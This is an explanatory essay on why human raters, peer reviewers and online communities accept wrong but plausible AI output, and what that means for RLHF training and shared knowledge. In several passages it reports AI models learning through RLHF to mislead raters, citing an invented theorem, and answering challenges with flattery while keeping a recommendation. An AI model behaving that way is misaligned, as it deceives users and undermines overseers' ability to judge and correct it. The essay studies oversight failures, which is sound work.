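# When wrong AI output looks right: human raters, peer reviewers, online communities and the effect on AI training

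## Plausibility, correctness and the mistakes an evaluator can make

Companies pay raters to compare chatbot answers, journals ask reviewers to assess manuscripts that artificial intelligence (AI) helped to write, and volunteers decide which AI-generated contributions stay on Wikipedia or in an open-source program. These evaluators often lack the time, knowledge or evidence to check everything, so they judge partly by how right it looks, and some of what they accept is wrong. Researchers study how often this happens because AI companies train new models on human judgments, and because people and later models learn from accepted work.

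First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, gives AI systems problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem from its June 2026 test about a quantity that spreads along a line, as heat does in a rod, while random noise disturbs it. The task was to determine whether such a system can have more than one statistical equilibrium. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced what it presented as a complete proof that there is at most one. It correctly showed that an equilibrium exists, but its argument that there is no second one applied a known result at every point, when the result holds only at "almost every" point, a technical phrase that permits exceptions. Handling those exceptions was the hard part of the problem. All three specialist referees recommended rejection, and the editors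 remarked that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

ChatGPT's failed proof reached a true conclusion, which another system, ProofCouncil, proved in the same test with an argument that the referees rated essentially flawless. ChatGPT's output was therefore right as a yes-or-no answer but wrong as a proof, which is what the problem asked for. An output is correct if it does what the task required, judged by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the output. The standard varies with the task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the consensus of three to five readers with no time limit as the standard for questions about a long text, and a battery of tests, 34 per problem on average, for computer programs.

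Mathematics has a stricter standard in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) is a mathematician's account of submitting a long paper to a number theory journal and being advised to formalise the argument in Lean first. Months of formalising it exposed a gap in the proof. The account also covers Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, which several independently written checkers accepted and no journal referee needed to certify. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind, because the checker also accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement.

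Plausibility is how right an output looks to a particular evaluator with particular time, knowledge and tools. ChatGPT's equilibrium proof was implausible to three specialists but might well have satisfied a mathematician from another field. Plausibility can also change while the text stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first believed that its attempt at one problem in an earlier round was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis from the community. Tools matter too. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and a program can pass two or three easy tests but fail a larger set.

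AI-written proofs are hard to judge at a glance. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to work out routine steps in detail and cover the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". A reader who spot-checks such a proof will therefore mostly see correct steps. Outside mathematics, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found in *Plausibility as Failure* that evaluators confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. The study had only three evaluators, all from the research team, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi uses the term "epistemia" for the general condition in which readers take fluent language as a substitute for truth.

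### Acceptance, false positives and discrimination

An evaluator who must accept or reject an output can go wrong by rejecting something right or by accepting something wrong. Let *a* be the share of right outputs that the evaluator accepts, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that the same evaluator accepts. Statisticians call *f* the false positive rate. Discrimination is the difference between them:

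J = a − f

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the same quantity under its statistical name, Youden's index. It equals 1 for an evaluator who accepts every right output and no wrong ones. It equals 0 for one who accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, whether by tossing a coin or by approving everything. A negative value means that the evaluator accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

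Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong, and an evaluator accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The evaluator accepts 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 16% of the 75 accepted answers are wrong. If the wrong answers become more convincing, the false positive rate might rise to 65%. (Wen and colleagues measured a rise of about this size in one experiment.) The evaluator then accepts 19.5 wrong answers on average instead of 12. The approval rate rises from 75% to 82.5%, and 23.6% of the accepted answers are wrong, although the model's accuracy hasn't changed. The table compares these two cases with three others.

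| Case | Wrong answers per 100 | Right ones accepted (a) | Wrong ones accepted (f) | Answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Discrimination (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 90% | 40% | 75 | 16% | 0.50 |
| Wrong answers look better | 30 | 90% | 65% | 82.5 | 23.6% | 0.25 |
| Evaluator cannot tell | 30 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 30% | 0 |
| Model errs half as often | 15 | 90% | 40% | 82.5 | 7.3% | 0.50 |
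| Model errs a third as often, careless evaluator | 10 | 90% | 65% | 87.5 | 7.4% | 0.25 |

To say that people "can no longer tell" right AI output from wrong is to say that their discrimination has fallen to zero, meaning they accept wrong answers at the same rate as right ones. The accepted answers are then wrong as often as the full set of answers, so approval carries no information. If discrimination has only fallen by half, an accepted answer is still more likely to be right than one picked at random. A false positive rate alone cannot settle which situation holds, because an evaluator who accepts only 5% of wrong answers has no discrimination if they also accept only 5% of right ones.

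In the fourth row, the model makes half as many errors and the evaluator is unchanged, which raises approval from 75% to 82.5%. Approval rose by the same amount when the model made just as many errors but its wrong answers became more convincing. Anyone who sees only the approval figure cannot tell which of these changes happened.

A better model lowers the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the last row the evaluator is as careless as in the second, yet fewer than one accepted answer in thirteen is wrong, because the model makes fewer mistakes. On these numbers, cutting the model's errors from 30 to about 21 per 100 would be enough to cancel out the effect of the higher false positive rate.

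Some AI systems became much better at producing correct proofs during 2026. Scientific American reported that when the First Proof organisers tried AI systems on their first ten problems early that year, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. First Proof (2026) announced that in the October round ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than the corresponding entry in June. The comparison is rough because the problems differed from round to round. Not every system did well. Every submission from the one entrant built on an openly downloadable model contained major errors, so an evaluator who accepted any of them would have made a mistake.

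A model can also give evaluators fewer wrong answers by declining some problems. The October round introduced negative marks for errors to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they could not solve it. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that *Siege*, a system based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems and got three right. Two of the five solutions it submitted fell short, compared with three of ten for GPT-6 Astra. Abstaining reduced the number of bad proofs that a referee might have accepted, but not the proportion of submitted proofs that were bad.

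### Hallucination, sycophancy, deception and authorship

"Hallucination" is the word that comes closest to describing the gap between looking right and being right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the behaviour to training and tests that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. This explains why models produce false statements, but not whether anyone accepts them. On another June problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper that matched almost exactly what it had to prove. The paper contained no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. The lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine for filing invented court cases had believed the cases were real, so of these two hallucinations only theirs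 was a false positive.

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. A sycophantic answer follows the user's opinion, so it is right whenever the user is right. Wen and colleagues list sycophancy, an assertive tone and length among the traits that lead people to approve flawed answers. A wrong answer can also win approval without sycophancy. The equilibrium problem was worded "prove or disprove", so the model had no hint of which result the problem's author hoped for.

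Deception, in the ordinary sense, requires an aim to create a false belief, but a wrong proof can mislead a reader without any such aim behind it. Wen and colleagues make a related distinction based on what developers intend, separating misleading behaviour that researchers deliberately build into a model from misleading behaviour that ordinary training produces as a side effect. A detection method that found deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on the side-effect kind. A good lie detector for AI, if one existed, might therefore still miss mistakes made without any aim to deceive.

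Evaluators can also misjudge who wrote a text. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at once and then say which was the human. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt the persona of a young, introverted internet user, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. One participant chose a chat partner as human because it had made an error, so mistakes can make a text look more human while making it less correct.

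Detecting that AI wrote an exam script is separate from judging whether its content is correct. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, entered 63 submissions written entirely by GPT-4 in psychology exams at the University of Reading, under the names of invented students. Markers failed to detect 94% of them and gave them grades about half a classification boundary above those of real students. If everything in one of these scripts was true, a marker who took it for a student's work and gave it a high grade was mistaken about the author but right about the content. The university still has a serious problem, because the grade doesn't measure what a student knows. It is unknown how many of the 63 scripts were entirely correct, since the grades are themselves markers' judgments. The First Proof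 referees knew that every solution came from an AI system, but they still had to find the errors.

### Where evaluators' errors might matter

Companies use preference-based training, most often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make models whose answers people like better. Raters look at model outputs, typically two answers to the same prompt, and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a rater would prefer. They need it because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. The language model then produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Wen and colleagues point out that the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses. If raters fall for a confident tone, for example, the reward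 model will score confident-sounding answers highly.

This procedure doesn't measure correctness directly. Training that raises approval from 75% to 82.5% may have halved the model's errors or made them more convincing, and researchers disagree about how much the latter happens. For code and mathematics, developers can often replace the rater's opinion with a verifiable reward, an automatic check such as running a set of tests, but some wrong programs also pass the tests.

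Rad and colleagues worked out what an imperfect check of either kind does to training. They modelled a popular algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. If *p* is the share of wrong answers the model gives, it changes over time as

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the scores. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With J above zero, wrong answers die out, slowly if J is small. At zero the model drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. Experiments on a small model learning to write Python, with artificial errors added to the scores, showed the same turning point at zero.

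This result is reassuring when an evaluator's discrimination has merely fallen, but it depends on every wrong answer having the same chance of acceptance. Some wrong answers fool human raters more easily than others, and training may favour those answers, in which case J would shrink as training went on. Rad and colleagues allow for such drift, but their equation then gives the direction of learning only at a given moment.

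Scalable oversight is the search for ways to help people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Some proposals have a second AI system criticise the first. In debate, two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. First Proof, which tests AI on math problems, shows why such help is needed. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some solutions from the first round were "nearly impossible to vet". For the second round, the organisers brought 30 mathematicians to Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions. Some of the correct ones were so clumsy that a mathematician took hours to decipher them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its ten solutions for $117. If checking still takes this much expert time as AI output gets cheaper and more difficult, people will either check less or need help with the checking. If that help comes from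 another AI system, the question is who evaluates that system.

The knowledge commons consists of sources that anyone can read and reuse, such as Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites, open-source code and the research literature. Its evaluators are mostly volunteers, and AI can now add to it faster than they can read. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open mathematical problems in one day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete machine-checked proofs for 42% of them. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

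A shared source can take in more wrong answers even when each entry is more likely to be right. The careless evaluator in the last row of the table lets through 6.5 wrong answers per 100, about half the 12 at the starting point. But if the better model also attracts ten times as many contributions, 65 wrong answers enter the source where 12 did before.

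## Why human raters approve wrong answers

People who cannot check a statement judge its truth partly by how easy it is to read. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", some true and some false. Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students called a statement true more often when its colour was easy to read, even though the colour had nothing to do with whether it was true. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

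Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, argue that it influences people because they have learned to treat it as a sign of truth, which it often accompanies in everyday life. The psychologist Christian Unkelbach showed that people can also learn the opposite. As Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025) recount in *Processing of veracity cues*, he first replicated the colour result, then added a training phase in which the easy-to-read statements tended to be false. Participants then trusted the faint statements more. Raters might likewise come to distrust polish if they found out which polished answers were wrong, but without that feedback they have no reason to change.

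Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) analysed ratings from 567 people who saw some statements twice, between a few minutes and a month apart. On average, they rated repeated statements 4.52 for truth and new ones 4.14, a difference known as the "illusory truth effect". *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for a shortage of small studies with null results. According to the review, the effect persists even in people who know the relevant facts, though not reliably for extremely implausible statements.

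These experiments used single sentences, mostly on subjects the participants knew little about, and found that participants leaned slightly towards believing them. The results make it plausible that the form of an AI answer affects whether raters approve it, but a rater reading a long answer to a real question has much more to judge it by than the colour of the text.

### Confident wording and longer explanations

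For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides, with added instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks, then marked the errors in 1,500 of the outputs without seeing the instructions. Tone might change how many errors an answer actually contains as well as how many the crowdworkers mark, so the researchers labelled 300 examples themselves for each type of error and used these labels as the expert standard.

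The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap widened when the answer sounded authoritative and narrowed when it sounded cautious. Crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the model's normal tone. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, probably because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing when they labelled the answers, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

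Complex language did not have the same effect as confident language. The crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. This fits poorly with a simple fluency account, which predicts that people will trust hard-to-read text less. Confidence seems to influence raters independently of how easy the text is to read.

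In another experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 outputs and a second group gave the same outputs an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. When the researchers included an answer to a different question, raters scored it below the genuine one more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factually accurate, even though a true statement stays true whichever question it answers. A bad overall impression had apparently affected their judgment of the facts, and a good impression might too.

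Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones when they have only the model's explanation to go by. The work appeared in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2025, as UC Irvine (2025) announced. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with an answer from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers summarised these estimates with a statistic called the AUC, the "area under the curve". If one picks a right and a wrong answer at random, the AUC is the probability that the person had more confidence in the right one. Guesswork gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. For an evaluator who can only accept or reject, and with ties counted as half, the AUC determines the discrimination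 J defined earlier:

J = 2 × AUC − 1

Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60, depending on the model, which corresponds to a J of about 0.2. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

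In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than in answers with short ones (about 34 words), and least confident in bare answers with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". This was true for both right and wrong answers. The extra text didn't help people tell the two apart. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to count as a decline.

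On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39%. Since the models were right on about half of all questions, these figures imply that participants accepted roughly 86% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, a J of only 0.08.

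Steyvers and colleagues made the test difficult. They chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, most participants had no specialist knowledge, and those who judged the short-answer questions were told not to look anything up. Participants did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt, and a confident tone is a useful guide if the model sounds confident only when it is likely to be right. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure" for a doubtful answer), participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models.

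### Error rates on ordinary answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) studied ChatGPT's own errors in unedited answers. They gave the free version 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. That version ran on GPT-3.5, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 get such questions wrong.

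Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, producing 56 pairs of ratings. They failed to recognise a wrong ChatGPT answer as wrong 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%, and rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 on average against 3.21. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, but that figure also depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong, so it doesn't show that errors attracted them.

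All 12 programmers copied code from at least one answer into a programming environment to test it, and seven searched for unfamiliar terms and read documentation. They still tended to miss errors when checking required running the code or working through long documentation. When asked about the errors they had missed, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between knowing a topic and catching errors in answers about it, but with so few participants, the study could have detected only a strong one.

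Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, tested newer models and found a much higher false positive rate. They asked 24 undergraduates to compare the answers that Claude Haiku, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro gave to ten questions about digital logic, the design of circuits that process ones and zeros. None of the models matched the official solution to any of the first seven questions. In 68% of their judgments on those seven, the students called a wrong answer correct.

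That number should be treated with considerable caution. The students chose which two models to compare and knew which one had written each answer, so they may have trusted a familiar brand. Another AI system, Perplexity, marked the answers against the official solutions and gave no partial credit. On two questions, all three models designed circuits that correctly divided a frequency by five or six but lacked the required connections. A student who accepted one of these designs was right that it worked but overlooked a constraint.

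The 68% also doesn't measure whether the students could tell right answers from wrong ones, because the first seven questions had no right answers to choose. On the last two, where all three models were right, students rated the answers as highly correct. They also chose "none of them" fairly often across the ten questions, so they were not approving every answer.

Raters may not hold their preferences very firmly either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted an experiment on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped for the alternative. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked for their reasons. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the participant gave reasons without pointing out the swap. One participant had picked a tentative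 answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The replacement wrongly stated that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% can include missed swaps between two correct answers, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also depends on a strict definition of detection. Two AI raters classified the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the displayed answer was not the one chosen. Some of the justifications without such a statement described the original choice. Many preferences were probably weak, as participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Wu's result is therefore more relevant to the value of a single preference than to how well people spot mistakes.

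### What expertise, sources, time and pay change

Most of the evaluators so far were students or crowdworkers. Specialists can do better, as the First Proof referees did when all three rejected ChatGPT's equilibrium proof. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some wrong ratings planted as a test. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, noticing 55% of the planted ratings that were four points off, compared with 29% of those that were two points off.

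These catch rates leave out experts who were only doubtful, because an error counted as caught only when the expert gave a low agreement score. The AUC, which uses the full range of scores, was 0.77, well above the 0.59 or 0.60 of Steyvers and colleagues' participants. The experts also rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI judge's, so the errors they missed seldom changed their verdict on the video.

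Professional experience helped less in a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). Some of the consultants worked with GPT-4, and the tasks fell both within and beyond its abilities. On tasks within its abilities, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and their work better. On the task beyond its abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those without it. The study dates from a September 2023 working paper, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

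People who question a model to check its advice may get only more persuasion. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and Warwick in which 72 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers examined all 4,339 prompts and the replies. When a consultant asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, it first produced more supporting statistics. When challenged further, it responded with apologies, flattery and a wider range of arguments, but kept the same recommendation. Walsh's account recommends checking facts outside the chat instead.

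The account doesn't say how often the consultants accepted a wrong recommendation. The education writer Stephen Downes points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, a model that keeps defending its recommendation may be no more at fault than a business student who does the same. The study is better evidence of what happens when people ask a chatbot to check itself than of how well they find errors.

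People hired online as experts may not have the relevant expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants decided whether the word "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not and 80.8% for students recruited locally. The declared experts probably did no better than other crowdworkers because the platform's "English language" expertise category did not make clear that it meant linguistics. The participants were not judging AI answers, but a study that finds no benefit from expertise may have the same problem.

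Raters can make up for some missing knowledge by checking sources. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed sections of AI-written medical answers. The medical experts needed information beyond what they knew in only 12% of their decisions. The fact-checkers needed research to identify an error 35% of the time. Before any research, the fact-checkers placed 47% of the sections in an error category, and they eventually judged that 75% contained an accuracy error. Without research, they would have missed many of these errors. Both groups also had earlier reviewers' comments to guide them, which a rater reading an answer for the first time doesn't have.

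Some tasks require only thought, not specialist knowledge or sources. In three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give correct advice on some puzzles and wrong advice on others. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working without the chatbot got about 46% of the puzzles right. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time.

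The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants who followed wrong advice would presumably have given the same answer unaided. The table compares these results with those of two other studies. Its rows differ in task as well as participants, so the differences between them don't measure the value of expertise alone.

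| Study | Evaluators and task | Right ones accepted (a) | Wrong ones accepted (f) | Discrimination (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Lay people, multiple-choice answers | about 86% | about 78% | about 0.08 |
| Shaw and Nave | People who consulted a chatbot on puzzles | over 90% | about 80% | a little over 0.1 |
| *EduPanel* | Experts, an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos | 90% | 56% | 0.34 |

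Shaw and Nave also tested the effect of time pressure and found that wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without it. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that they became far more likely to question and override wrong advice, although it still reduced their accuracy. People who liked analytical thinking more were also better at resisting wrong advice, while those who trusted AI more followed it more often.

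Payment and feedback were combined, so it is unclear which of them helped. *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2021) reports an experiment on repeated statements that used money alone. Participants with money at stake took longer over their judgments, but they were no more accurate and no less inclined to answer "true". Perhaps the extra time didn't help because thinking for longer cannot supply a fact that a person doesn't know.

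People overlook mistakes even in material they know well. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. In one experiment in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, 298 students answered 20 questions that each contained a false detail like this. They could reply that a question was unanswerable in that form, but they still answered an average of 7.74 of the 20 as if nothing were wrong, across groups with no, low and high payment.

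### Polish, ability and effort

Raters might approve wrong answers because they prefer polish, because they cannot check, or because they don't bother to check. If they prefer polish, they should approve longer or more confident answers more often, even when the content is no better. If they cannot check, knowledge and sources should help them catch errors, but extra effort should not. If they don't bother to check, payment or feedback should be enough to help them catch more errors.

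Polish is the explanation with the most direct experimental support, because both Hosking and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of answers and found that people's judgments changed too. This happens with right answers as well as wrong ones. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence but left their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about the same, so a preference for length cannot explain why that ability was so low to begin with. People also resist polish when they have something better to judge by. In Kabir and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's answers were more formal and more positive in tone than the human ones, yet the programmers mostly preferred the human answers, and ten of the 12 named correctness as their main reason.

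Being unable to check answers explains why raters struggle to tell right from wrong better than a lack of scepticism does, at least for lay people facing specialist questions. Steyvers and colleagues' participants did worse than the model when they overruled it, so more scepticism would not have made their answers more accurate. Professional fact-checkers also needed research to find many of the errors. But being able to check an answer is of limited use to people who don't know which part of it to doubt. Kabir and colleagues' programmers could run code and look things up, and they still missed 39% of the wrong answers.

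In both the BCG experiment and the puzzles, people did worse with a misleading AI system than others did without one, so some of them must have been able to find the right answer. They may have skipped the work, or they may have done it and then abandoned their answer for the AI's. People did better with payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which suggests that many had skipped the work. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

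Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers passed nearly all of the attention checks but still underestimated factual errors, so "careless" describes them poorly. The attention checks took only a glance, because workers just had to notice that an answer belonged to a different question, while finding a false claim in a fluent summary means comparing it with the article. Raters can therefore be attentive and still do little checking. How much they check probably depends on how long it takes and whether anyone will notice the difference. That would explain why polish matters so much in some studies and so little in others, since raters would rely on it when they can't or don't check.

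Some raters may notice a problem and let it pass. Nine participants in Wu's experiment objected to none of their four swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out late, or taken the wrong text for a fault in the website and carried on. A company that collects only preferences could not tell these raters from those who had seen nothing wrong.

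## What peer reviewers catch and what they miss

Journal editors choose peer reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, send them the whole manuscript and usually give them weeks to read it, advantages that students and crowdworkers lack. Even so, in studies done years before authors could use chatbots, reviewers missed most of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts.

### Planted errors before AI

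In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a British medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent in reports commented on an average of two. About one in six found none, and nobody found more than five. The researchers were testing whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they have to sign their reports, but neither made a difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

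In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested 607 BMJ reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Training some of them after the first paper had only a slight effect. The reviewers found about one in five of the minor errors, according to Houghton's *Keep calm and carry on* (2022).

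A reviewer can miss two thirds of the errors in a bad paper and still reject it, so the false positive rate for whole papers may be much lower than the share of errors missed. Houghton notes that some reviewers recommended rejection after finding one fatal flaw, without listing the other eight errors. The reviewers who recommended rejection also found more errors. Over 60% of them noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

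Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding an error, all three would miss it 34% of the time. But the chances are not independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, so adding two more reviewers would hardly have helped.

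Reviewers were letting errors through before AI, so a wrong paper that passes review today is weak evidence that AI has made reviewing worse. AI could still add to the problem by making wrong papers harder to recognise or by producing more of them.

### When good writing stops being a sign of good research

Reviewers have had some reason to treat careful writing as a sign of careful research. People who understand their results can usually explain them with less effort than people who don't, so polish costs more to produce for weak work. Suppose that a polished paper is worth B to its author in better chances of publication, and that the polishing costs c₁ for a strong paper and c₂ for a weak one. Authors polish when the benefit exceeds the cost, so polish separates strong papers from weak ones as long as

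c₁ < B < c₂

A writing tool that brings both costs below B makes polishing worthwhile for everyone, and polish then tells a reviewer nothing.

Good writing is an imperfect signal of a strong submission. Suppose half of all submissions are strong, and that 80% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written submission is then strong 73% of the time. If a cheap writing tool raises both figures to 95%, a well-written submission is strong only 50% of the time, the same as one picked at random. The signal can even reverse. If researchers use the tool more on weak submissions, so that 90% of the weak ones but only 60% of the strong ones are well written, a well-written submission is strong 40% of the time.

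*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a reversal of this kind in a study of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. To find the AI-assisted ones, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the vocabulary of the two versions, and looked for the AI vocabulary in later abstracts. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. Their stand-in for quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

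More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern held in all three preprint collections, which together cover most of the natural and social sciences, and also when the researchers counted promotional language instead of measuring complexity. They repeated the analysis on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference that publishes its referee reports even for rejected papers. Reviewers gave AI-assisted papers lower scores the more complex the writing was.

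The study by Kusumegi and colleagues doesn't show that more wrong papers are getting past reviewers. They conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but their evidence that the papers were weak is that reviewers scored them low or that no journal had published them, so on average the language didn't fool reviewers. Reviewers can no longer rely on complex language as a quick sign of good work, and they may now need more time to reach the same verdict.

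Nobody checked the results independently, so the study doesn't show that the papers were wrong. Some reviewers may have recognised a chatbot's style and marked papers down for it, in which case some of those papers were better than their scores. Some preprints that were still unpublished in June 2024 may also have been waiting for a decision, although this doesn't affect the ICLR scores.

Kusumegi and colleagues list further limits. Their detector reads only abstracts, and it almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit what the AI writes. Authors decided for themselves whether to use AI, so the study can't establish that AI caused the change. The data predate models that reason at length before answering, and the researchers say later work will have to check whether these models strengthen, change or reverse the pattern.

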